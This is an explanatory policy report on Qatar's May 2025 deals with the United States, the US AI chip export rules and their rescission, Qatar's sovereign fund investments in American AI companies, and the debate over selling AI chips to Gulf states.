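# Qatar's AI deals of May 2025 and US chip export policy

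## US export rules for AI chips and Qatar's place in them, to May 2025

On 14 May 2025 President Trump and the Emir of Qatar met in Doha and announced economic commitments that the White House valued at $1.2 trillion. A day earlier the US Commerce Department had said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that was about to cap how many advanced AI chips Qatar and most other countries could buy. An AI data centre is of little use without such chips. American companies design nearly all of the best ones, and Qatar cannot import them without the US government's permission.

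### Chips, licences and the Gulf

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. It mostly multiplies and adds numbers, trillions of times a second, and developers wire thousands of chips together. People who work on export policy usually count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Newer chips such as Nvidia's GB300 each do several times as much work as an H100.

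The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of AI chips. It writes the Export Administration Regulations and decides applications for export licences, which permit the shipment of a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that under a 2018 law Commerce can require a licence for the first export from the United States, for a re-export from one foreign country to another, and for a transfer within a country. A Qatari data centre that wanted to sell its H100s to a neighbour would therefore have to apply to BIS again.

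BIS first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), traces the policy to worries about the Chinese military's use of AI. The firm also reports BIS's finding that Chinese companies got around the controls by buying through subsidiaries in countries the rules did not cover. The movement of chips to buyers whom the rules bar from having them is called diversion.

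In October 2023 BIS widened the licence requirement to three groups of countries: D:1, which raise national security concerns; D:4, which raise concerns about missile technology; and D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. Supplement No. 1 to Part 740 of the regulations lists Qatar in D:4, along with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. BIS exempted countries that also belong to certain groups of close partners, including Israel, which is also in D:4. Qatar came under the chip controls because it was on the missile technology list, and from late 2023 a shipment of H100s to Doha needed a licence.

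### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, to give the rule its full name, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. The official record, BIS (2025), gives 13 January as the date it took effect, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the entire world and then relaxed it by country. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, sets out three tiers:

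- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could generally buy chips for use there without a licence, provided they certified that they would meet certain conditions.
- Tier 2 was every country in neither of the other tiers. Qatar fell here, as did the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Each country had a cap, and BIS would presume in favour of licence applications until a country had used it up.
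- Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would presume against any application.

The nationality of the buyer's ultimate parent company mattered as well as the location of the chips, so a Qatari-owned data centre in London would still have counted as a Tier 2 customer. Law firms differed slightly on how BIS would treat applications above the cap. Perkins Coie expected BIS to deny them outright, while Gibson Dunn described a presumption of denial, which leaves a little room for exceptions.

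BIS set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for the years 2025 to 2027. TPP is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules, and the formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is included because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on, and if a chip can work at several sizes, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (a figure that already includes the factor of 2), so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,830. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The 2023 controls cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Dividing 790 million by 15,830 gives roughly 49,900 chips,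 which is why most accounts give the figure as 50,000.

The cap was tighter than the figure of 50,000 H100s suggests. The allowance covered the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have to wait until after 2027 for more. Because BIS counted computing power, better chips also used it up faster. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculates that 790 million TPP would cover 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 GB300s. It puts the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), held about $524 billion at the time and could have paid for the country's whole three-year allowance with a quarter of one percent of its assets. Buildings and power would have cost extra, but money was clearly not what limited Qatar under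 this rule.

### Ways past the cap

A buyer outside Tier 3 could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without the chips counting against the national allowance. Buyers who wanted enough chips for a large AI data centre had three other routes.

One way for a Tier 2 country to get more chips was for its government to sign an arrangement with Washington, which could double the country's cap to about 100,000 chips. The Biden White House said these arrangements would align the partner's policies on export control, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

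Another route was for individual companies. Any company from outside Tier 3 could apply to become a "national validated end user", a status tied to one country and open to a Qatari firm in Qatar. The White House described the allowance as 320,000 chips over two years. Harithas gives the schedule in H100-equivalents, with a company allowed about 100,000 installed by the end of 2025, 270,000 a year later and the full 320,000 only at the end of 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these chips would not have counted against the country's cap. In theory, Qatar could have reached about 420,000 H100-equivalents with a government agreement and one approved company, more than eight times the basic cap.

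Applicants had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains, and get approval from four federal departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy). Harithas expected these companies to face particular scrutiny over Chinese equipment in their networks. BIS also "strongly encouraged" them to have an agreement between governments in place first, so the second route relied partly on the first.

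The third route was for cloud companies from Tier 1, in practice mostly the big American ones. As "universal validated end users" they could put chips in Tier 2 countries without a licence for each shipment. A company could place no more than 7% of its total computing power in any single Tier 2 country and no more than 25% in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have placed up to 70,000 in Qatar, and again these would not have counted towards the national cap. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for such a location requirement.

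The limit of 50,000 chips applied to buyers the US government had not vetted. A government or company that accepted US security terms could buy many more, and BIS decided who qualified.

### Purpose and objections

The White House said the rule was meant to ensure that the world's AI ran on American technology and that adversaries could not abuse it. BIS also wanted to close a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company barred from importing H100s could rent time on them in a data centre abroad, so the new rule made several of its exemptions conditional on the buyer not supplying that kind of service.

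Harithas says the caps were also meant to leave fewer spare chips that could be smuggled to China, and to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the leading edge of AI. Gibson Dunn reports BIS's explanation that the company allowances corresponded to computing clusters about 12 months behind those needed to train the most advanced models, which supports his account. The rule also introduced the first licence requirement for the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of the most powerful closed models.

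Nvidia was among the companies that opposed the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Critics argued that such broad restrictions would weaken American companies' position in the market and that foreign competitors would fill the gap and catch up, according to *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, by another law firm, Morrison Foerster. It is unclear how soon they could do so. Harithas, who also criticized the rule, judged in February 2025 that China's Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term.

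Harithas himself objected to the rule's treatment of the middle tier. Poland and the Baltic states had firmly backed US security policy, yet the rule put them in Tier 2 with Yemen. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had AI plans that depended on getting more computing power. Defenders of the rule could answer that few Tier 2 countries were serious contenders in AI anyway, and Harithas conceded that the United States and Tier 1 already had more than 75% of AI data-centre capacity. He thought this answer missed the point, because rich countries with AI ambitions would resent being forbidden to compete and having to depend on Washington's goodwill, even if they were unlikely to succeed. He expected them to seek promotion to Tier 1 first and, if that failed, to move gradually away from the United States, perhaps towards the open models that Chinese developers release for free.

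### The rescission of 13 May 2025

The Trump administration took up both lines of criticism. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, another law firm, Jenner & Block, quotes the bureau calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS promised a replacement but didn't say when it would come or what it would contain. In the meantime, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told his enforcement officials not to enforce the existing rule.

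Morrison Foerster noted that several news outlets had connected the timing with Trump's tour of the Gulf. Another, simpler explanation is that the compliance deadline was 15 May, two days away, and an administration that disliked the rule had to act before then. BIS's notice does not mention Qatar or any other Gulf state.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day to tell companies what it would treat as a warning sign or a likely offence. The documents were not regulations. One covered advanced Chinese chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend series. BIS presumes that the makers of these chips broke US export rules in designing or producing them, so anyone who buys or uses one without authorisation, in any country, risks US penalties. This made Huawei a riskier choice for any Gulf state considering it as a second supplier.

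The second document dealt with data centres that train AI models for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that supplying chips to such a data centre can require a licence if the supplier knows the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The third document listed signs of diversion, such as an undisclosed delivery address or a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of any AI company founded since then. BIS advised exporters to check who owns new customers and to visit their data centres or send auditors.

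### What the rescission left in place

The announcement changed less for Qatar than the headlines suggested. Baker McKenzie concluded that it appeared to return the chip rules to their state before January 2025, which included the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Qatar still needed a licence when the two leaders met in Doha on 14 May, as it had on 12 May. It no longer faced a future cap, but it had received no chips. It had also lost the licence-free allowance for small orders and the published terms under which a government or company could qualify for more. The number of chips Qatar might get, and what it would have to give in return, now depended on BIS's decisions on individual applications or on an agreement between the two governments.

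The announcement also did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS wrote in one version of its text that Commerce had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. When GAO asked which was correct, Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had initiated one. It had not taken any of the formal steps. GAO therefore found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although nobody was enforcing it. GAO also held that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS had sent a draft replacement for White House review but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old text was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

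BIS removed most of the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, through a rule mainly about remote access, the use of chips over a network by customers in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) both confirm the repeal. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule, an exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The 2026 rule also put the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 back into the regulations. Four days later, the United States and Qatar signed the agreement that allows Qatar up to 300,000 chips.

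## The Doha announcements of May 2025 and Qatar's investments since

The White House gave two totals for the Doha meeting of 14 May 2025: $1.2 trillion for an "economic exchange" with Qatar, and $243.5 billion for deals with American companies and defence plans. During the visit, QIA also promised to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years. The White House did not explain how the three figures overlap, and only the $243.5 billion is detailed enough to check.

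### The $243.5 billion

*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $1.2 Trillion Economic Commitment in Qatar* (2025), a White House fact sheet, gives the details. It calls the deals it lists "just a few of the many", but they add up to exactly the $243.5 billion total, so the total probably includes no others.

| Item | Value ($ billion) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing and GE Aerospace: up to 210 aircraft for Qatar Airways | 96 | Purchase |
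| General Atomics: MQ-9B drones | nearly 2 | Purchase |
| Raytheon: system for shooting down drones | 1 | Purchase |
| Parsons: 30 engineering projects | up to 97 | Contracts for work |
| McDermott: seven offshore gas projects | 8.5 | Contracts for work |
| Defence cooperation, including Al Udeid Air Base | over 38 | Statement of intent |
| Quantinuum: quantum computing venture | up to 1 | Investment |

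Purchases make up $99 billion (41%) of the total, and contracts for work make up $105.5 billion (43%). Another 16% comes from a statement of intent about "potential investments" in defence, including help with the costs of Al Udeid, the American base outside Doha. The remaining 0.4% is investment in the ordinary sense. Nearly all of the money would go from Qatar to American companies in return for goods and services.

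The purchases alone equal about 26 years of American exports to Qatar at the 2024 rate of $3.8 billion a year. The fact sheet credits the Boeing order with 154,000 American jobs a year and "over 1 million" in total. The total appears to count the same job again every year.

Some of the items are also less firm, or less new, than the total suggests. *Qatar to double US investments* (Pasquali, 2025) reports that Qatar Airways ordered 160 aircraft and took an option on 50 more. McDermott's seven projects were already "active". They supply Qatar's own expansion of liquefied natural gas (LNG) production, although the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University described the $8.5 billion as investment in American energy infrastructure.

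The Parsons figure is the largest on the list and the hardest to interpret. The fact sheet gives no dates or clients for the 30 projects and says only that Parsons "has successfully won" them. Parsons' revenue from all customers was less than $7 billion in 2024, so the $97 billion is more likely to be the full cost of the projects than the fees Qatar will pay the company.

None of the seven items is an AI or chip deal. The closest is the quantum computing venture. During the same tour, Saudi Arabia and the UAE both announced plans to import American chips.

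### The quantum computing venture

Quantinuum, an American quantum computing company, agreed to set up a joint venture with Al Rabban Capital, a private Qatari investment firm. Quantum computers use the quantum states of particles to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary computer far too long. They are different from AI data centres, and AI chips cannot replace them.

The one investment on the list is mostly an investment in Qatar, although the White House wrote that the venture would support both American and Qatari jobs. According to Quantinuum (2025), the joint venture is a Qatari company, and Qatar is to invest up to $1 billion over ten years in the technology and training that it provides. Semafor (2025) reported that Quantinuum would bring the hardware and expertise, while the Qatari government would build the infrastructure, pay for research and run courses for young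 Qataris.

Crowell & Moring (2025), the law firm that advised Quantinuum, mentioned export controls among the issues it worked on. Quantinuum later signed a partnership with Invest Qatar, the country's investment promotion agency, and Quantinuum's chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, spoke of "launching our presence in Qatar". It is unclear how much of the $1 billion Qatar has spent.

### The $1.2 trillion "economic exchange"

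The fact sheet says the two leaders signed an agreement "to generate an economic exchange worth at least $1.2 trillion". It doesn't define "economic exchange" or set a deadline, referring only to "the coming decade and beyond". Reuters noted at the time that the White House had offered no comprehensive breakdown.

QIA's chief executive, Mohammed Saif al-Sowaidi, said a week later that the fund's $500 billion was part of the $1.2 trillion, according to the Gulf Times (2025). If the $243.5 billion of deals is also part of it, about $456 billion remains unexplained. But the White House's *Trillions in Great Deals Secured for America Thanks to President Trump* (2025) lists the deals separately from the $1.2 trillion, which would leave $700 billion unexplained. Ordinary trade could not account for either amount, since imports and exports between the two countries totaled only $5.64 billion in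 2024.

Qatar's economy produces about $220 billion a year, so the $1.2 trillion equals about five and a half years of national output. Spreading it over a decade would take more than half of output every year. Qatar also has large savings, but QIA's entire fund is less than half of the $1.2 trillion.

The Center on Global Energy Policy criticized that spring's investment announcements, which came from companies such as Apple as well as from governments, because the pledges were not binding and some covered spending already planned or under way. The White House was open about this for the UAE. The full title of its *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes a further $1.4 trillion as "previously committed". For Qatar the evidence is thinner. McDermott's projects are one example, and there may be others in the unexplained part. The Qatar fact sheet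 also mentions $18 billion of projects in Texas that the state company QatarEnergy began with American partners from 2019 onward, but excludes them from the $243.5 billion.

The Center also compared the Gulf states with Japan, which had proposed $1 trillion of new investment but already had about $783 billion in the United States. Japan's proposal was a modest expansion, while the Gulf states would have to invest far more each year than they had been, which makes their totals harder to believe.

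### QIA's pledge of $500 billion

QIA's promise is more specific. It names the investor and sets a period of ten years, and the fund has described where it expects the money to go. Qatar News Agency reported that Al Mannai, the head of QIA's American advisory arm, named AI, data centres and health care as areas for investment. Al-Sowaidi, who ran the fund's US office before becoming chief executive, said a major part would go to AI and digital technology.

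Al-Sowaidi gave commercial reasons for the pledge. Qatar is expanding its LNG production, and the Emir has said that much of the extra revenue will go into a fund for future generations. Al-Sowaidi estimates that the United States makes up 60% of the world's tradable markets, so he expects most of the new money to go there. He did not present the pledge as payment for chips or anything else.

Spread evenly, $500 billion over ten years is $50 billion a year, a little under a tenth of the fund's assets. Yet at the Qatar Economic Forum on 20 May, al-Sowaidi described the pace relative to past spending. Pasquali quotes him as saying the fund would probably be buying "more than double what we've been doing" over the previous five or six years. Gulf News' *Qatar’s wealth fund sees US spend doubling after $500 billion pledge* gives a slightly weaker version, in which spending would double and in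 some years more than double.

The two statements agree only if QIA was already investing about $25 billion a year in the United States. Over five or six years that would be $125 billion to $150 billion, or 24% to 29% of the fund. QIA discloses little about its yearly spending, but the available figures suggest a much slower pace. According to the White House, Qatari investors of all kinds put $3.3 billion into greenfield projects (new sites and facilities) in the United States in 2023. In a headline on AGBI, the business news site that published Pasquali's article, a minister puts Qatar's investment in the United States at over $30 billion.

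If Qatar made all of that $30 billion of investment in the previous six years, which is the most favourable assumption, it invested $5 billion a year. Doubling that pace gives $10 billion a year, or $100 billion over the decade, a fifth of the pledge. The minister's figure may well leave out ordinary holdings of shares and bonds, and a fund of QIA's size would have a lot of those in New York. But unless the missing holdings are very large, doubling the pace would not reach $500 billion.

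QIA could narrow the gap by counting every purchase and ignoring what it sells, in which case the same dollar could count several times in ten years as the fund moves from one investment to the next. It could also invest slowly at first and much faster once the new gas revenue arrives. Al-Sowaidi's later remarks fit the second explanation. *QIA maintains investment pace, looks at long-term opportunities, says CEO* (Joseph Varghese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Al-Sowaidi again tied the fund's American plans to the expected growth in LNG revenue. He also said that the New York office would grow to 40 or 45 people within three years. That is a small staff for $50 billion a year, although QIA also invests through outside managers.

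### The money in American AI

QIA was investing in AI before Trump's visit. Al-Sowaidi said in May 2025 that the fund had started buying into data centres about ten years earlier. It had put $500 million into the software company Databricks in 2025 and, according to the Gulf Times, had also invested "significantly" in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Three more deals followed within months of the pledge. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) reported in September that QIA had joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a $10 billion round for xAI. The fund had also committed about $1 billion to a data centre venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Bloomberg thought the deals showed the fund "swiftly following through" on its pledge.

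QIA invested more in Anthropic in 2026. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the fund among the investors in Anthropic's February round. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA also took part in the next round. In July the fund joined a $1 billion round for SambaNova, an American designer of AI chips, according to the Gulf Times' *QIA participates in SambaNova's $1bn Series E funding round* (2026).

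| Date | Company | Whole round | QIA's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Databricks | no figure given | $500 million |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | no figure given |
| September 2025 | xAI | $10 billion | no figure given |
| September 2025 | Blue Owl venture | no figure given | about $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | no figure given |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | no figure given |
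| July 2026 | SambaNova | $1 billion | no figure given |

Headlines about these deals usually report the size of the whole round, which gives little indication of how much Qatar invested. The five rounds with a known size raised a total of $119 billion. QIA's own contributions are public only for Databricks and Blue Owl, and total $1.5 billion.

QIA's part in the largest round may have been modest. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of the leaders of the $65 billion round, published a list of six co-leading investors and 18 other significant ones. The list includes Abu Dhabi's MGX but not QIA.

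If QIA supplied a tenth of every round, which is a generous assumption, its AI spending since the pledge would be about $13 billion, including Blue Owl. At $50 billion a year, it should have invested about $75 billion in the United States in the eighteen months to November 2026. QIA may still be on schedule, because property, health care and listed shares also count towards the pledge, but the AI deals do not show that it is.

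The US-Israeli war on Iran began at the end of February 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's $30 billion round. Al-Sowaidi said in October that a long conflict could raise risks for inflation, logistics and infrastructure, but that the war had not changed the fund's pace of investment. QIA's deals with Anthropic and SambaNova after February partly support him, since they show that it kept investing. But its share of those rounds is unknown, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the war reduced its spending.

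### Does Gulf money buy influence over AI companies?

Critics object to Gulf states owning any part of American AI developers. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard over Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. Anthropic published a policy paper in May 2026 arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, but the paper did not mention that one such government owned part of the company. Biddle's criticism would also apply to Qatar, another monarchy.

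In July 2025 Wired reported on a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. He argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without access to such capital Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the front of the field.

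The usual reply to critics is that the stakes are small and carry no control. Justin Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's May 2026 round valued the company at $965 billion. At that valuation, $1 billion would buy about 0.1% of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing in November, describes two barriers to outside control. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects the majority of the board. On most other matters, a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. However, the founders' share dates only from the listing, and none of this applies to xAI or the other companies in which QIA has invested.

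These rules deal with formal control, but according to Wired, Amodei was more worried about soft power, because a company that hopes for money in the next round has a reason to please the investor now. His answer was to take the money Anthropic could get without conditions and refuse any conditions added later. A sovereign fund with a very small stake could still have this influence if the company had few other sources for billions of dollars. Anthropic has been less exposed to it since its listing, for which investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to Bloomberg.

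Amodei was willing to accept Gulf investors, but he still opposed building large data centres for training AI models in the Gulf, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control of that part of the AI supply chain.

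## The dispute over selling AI chips to the Gulf, May 2025 to October 2026

Amodei's objection to large data centres in the Gulf was part of a wider dispute in Washington. At first it was mainly about the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because Trump's tour had produced plans for large numbers of American chips in those two countries but not in Qatar.

### What Qatar's neighbours obtained

On 15 May 2025, the day after the Doha meeting, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, enough to power a major city. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, and several American companies would help run it. Only large American cloud companies and approved providers would be able to use its computing power.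 Ebrahim's *What Gulf Arab states got, and didn’t get, out of Trump’s visit* quotes an estimate by Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips.

Two days earlier, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) had described a draft deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies building in the UAE. According to the White House, the UAE promised in return to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised strong protections against diversion.

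The Saudi commitments were looser. The main items in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) were a $20 billion plan by the Saudi company DataVolt for data centres and energy in the United States, and $80 billion of technology investment "in both countries" by a group that included DataVolt, Google and Oracle. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 chips to Humain, Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company. DW puts the deal at hundreds of thousands of chips, so the 18,000 were probably a first instalment.

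Qatar does not seem to have asked for chips during the visit. Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US 'Pax Silica' as it races to catch up* (2026) names Saudi Arabia and the UAE as the states that lobbied for them, and describes Qatar as slower to take up AI. Ebrahim thought Qatar's biggest gain from the visit was Trump's promise to protect it.

Qatar did have some American AI chips. The Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo signed a deal with Nvidia in 2024 (Mills, *Nvidia to launch in Middle East amid U.S. curbs on AI exports*, 2024). In July 2025 it opened a cloud service in Qatar that runs on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 (w.media, *Ooredoo launches NVIDIA powered sovereign AI cloud services in Qatar*, 2025). But Qatar had no state company comparable to G42 or Humain until December 2025, when QIA set up Qai. Qai and the asset manager Brookfield then agreed to invest $20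 billion in AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, was central to the talks with the UAE. He wrote that American companies still had the best technology, but "we are no longer the only game in town". He argued that China was catching up fast and that whichever country built its network of partners fastest would win. This implies that a Gulf state that cannot get American chips will eventually buy Huawei's. UnHerd points out that China is already the largest trading partner of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

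In 2025 the threat from Huawei was still mostly a forecast, because the company was well behind Nvidia and buyers of its AI chips risked US penalties. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, thought Washington's bargaining position was probably the strongest it would have for years, and wanted it to demand more in return for the chips. The fear of Huawei can also be used to argue for selling to almost anyone, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited it in December 2026 to oppose restrictions on sales to China itself.

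Supporters also valued the Gulf's money and energy. The Commerce Department said it wanted to promote exports of "the American tech stack", meaning chips and the software and services that run on them. Middle East Eye reports that commercial electricity in Saudi Arabia costs 30% to 50% less than the global average. The heat offsets part of that advantage. According to SweetCrudeReports' *Qatar bets on cheap power to catch up in Gulf AI race* (2025), data centres in the Middle East draw 1.79 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with 1.56 worldwide. The same computing therefore takes about 15% more electricity, but at Saudi prices that electricity would still cost 20% to 43% less than the global average.

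A large data centre should also be fairly easy to inspect. The newest chips come in heavy server racks, and an official can visit the building and count them. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters (in the article SweetCrudeReports republished) that the United States wanted detailed reports and on-site checks to establish where every chip was and who was using it.

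### The case against

Critics in Congress worried most about China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said the UAE deal needed "verifiable guardrails" and recalled his committee's earlier concerns about G42. G42 had agreed to divest from Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, but some Pentagon officials doubted it would cut its Chinese ties completely, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, dismissed such fears as naive, according to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*.

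The general evidence of smuggling has since become much stronger. On 1 December 2026 Huang spent 12 hours in a closed-door interview with members of Congress. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged some diversion to China. AFP's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) took him to mean Nvidia's chips, while AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026) reports him as saying they were not necessarily Nvidia's. Huang settled the question two days later by telling the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Peninsula's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledges AI chip smuggling into China* (2026) calls this a reversal of his earlier position.

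Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything and blamed a complicated supply chain with "sources of leakages". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying about the issue to make money. Nothing Huang said in AP's account linked the smuggled computers to the Gulf. But his explanation weakens the argument from inspection, because counting racks in a finished data centre will not reveal chips that disappeared on the way there unless the inspector compares the count with what Nvidia shipped.

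Inspectors also can't tell by looking at a rack in Abu Dhabi or Doha whether a Chinese company is renting time on it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to stop Chinese customers from using exported chips to train advanced models or for military work, but they opposed a complete ban because they thought the United States benefits when Chinese companies depend on foreign cloud services. BIS could put such limits into export licences. When it later exempted some Emirati buyers from licensing, it also removed those limits, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026). General controls on dangerous end uses still applied, and in November 2026 BIS issued a separate rule on remote access.

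Critics also objected that the deals would move the most advanced AI development abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on course to build data centres on the scale of the leading American ones. The draft deal would have given G42 1 million to 1.5 million. Supporters could reply that American companies would get four fifths of the UAE's chips and that the UAE had promised to match its data centres with equally large ones in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves noted that many countries seeking chips were short of the talent needed to train competitive models.

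The governments published few of the terms, so outsiders could not judge the safeguards or the price. Officials approved the first exports to the UAE in October 2025 without disclosing the value of the chips or of the matching investment, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). Even supporters saw this as a weakness. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) argued for the approvals but also for clear public standards.

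### Conflicts of interest and the Boeing 747

The secrecy made it harder to answer suspicions about private interests. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, runs G42. Just Security reports that, before Commerce approved chips for G42, he paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency company set up by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. He therefore had a financial relationship with the president's family while his company was waiting for the government's decision. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approval, and the administration had its own strategic reasons to favour the UAE.

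Qatar's equivalent was a Boeing 747-8, which Trump accepted in May 2025, initially for use as Air Force One. The Circuit's *Trump moves on to Qatar after bounty of deals in Saudi Arabia* valued it at $400 million. Democrats in Congress criticised the gift, and other critics accused Qatar of trying to buy influence. The Qatari prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al-Thani, asked why his country would need to buy influence, given that it had helped the United States fight terrorism, evacuate Afghanistan and free hostages.

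The aircraft is weak evidence of a trade for chips. Qatar gave it but got no chip deal during the May 2025 tour, and waited another eighteen months for one. The gift may have helped to win the promise of protection, or goodwill that mattered later, but neither can be established from the public record.

### Qatar's position and the Iran war

Some of the objections apply less to Qatar. The complaints about Huawei concerned G42, and Qai did not exist until the end of 2025. Qatar was also a much smaller market, with five data centres against 35 in the UAE and 20 in Saudi Arabia. Jonathan Atkin, an analyst at the bank RBC, told Reuters that 500 megawatts by 2029 would be notable progress for Qatar. Just Security estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its newest generation in 2025. At that rate, 500 megawatts, a tenth of the power planned for the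 Abu Dhabi campus, would be enough for about 175,000 chips, well above the tens of thousands that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought manageable.

Remote access is as much of a risk in Doha as in Abu Dhabi. The argument based on money and energy applies to Qatar at least as well as to its neighbours, since Qatar has plenty of gas and a large sovereign wealth fund for a population of barely three million. Soliman thought American cloud companies would welcome a country with spare energy that would pay for construction up front.

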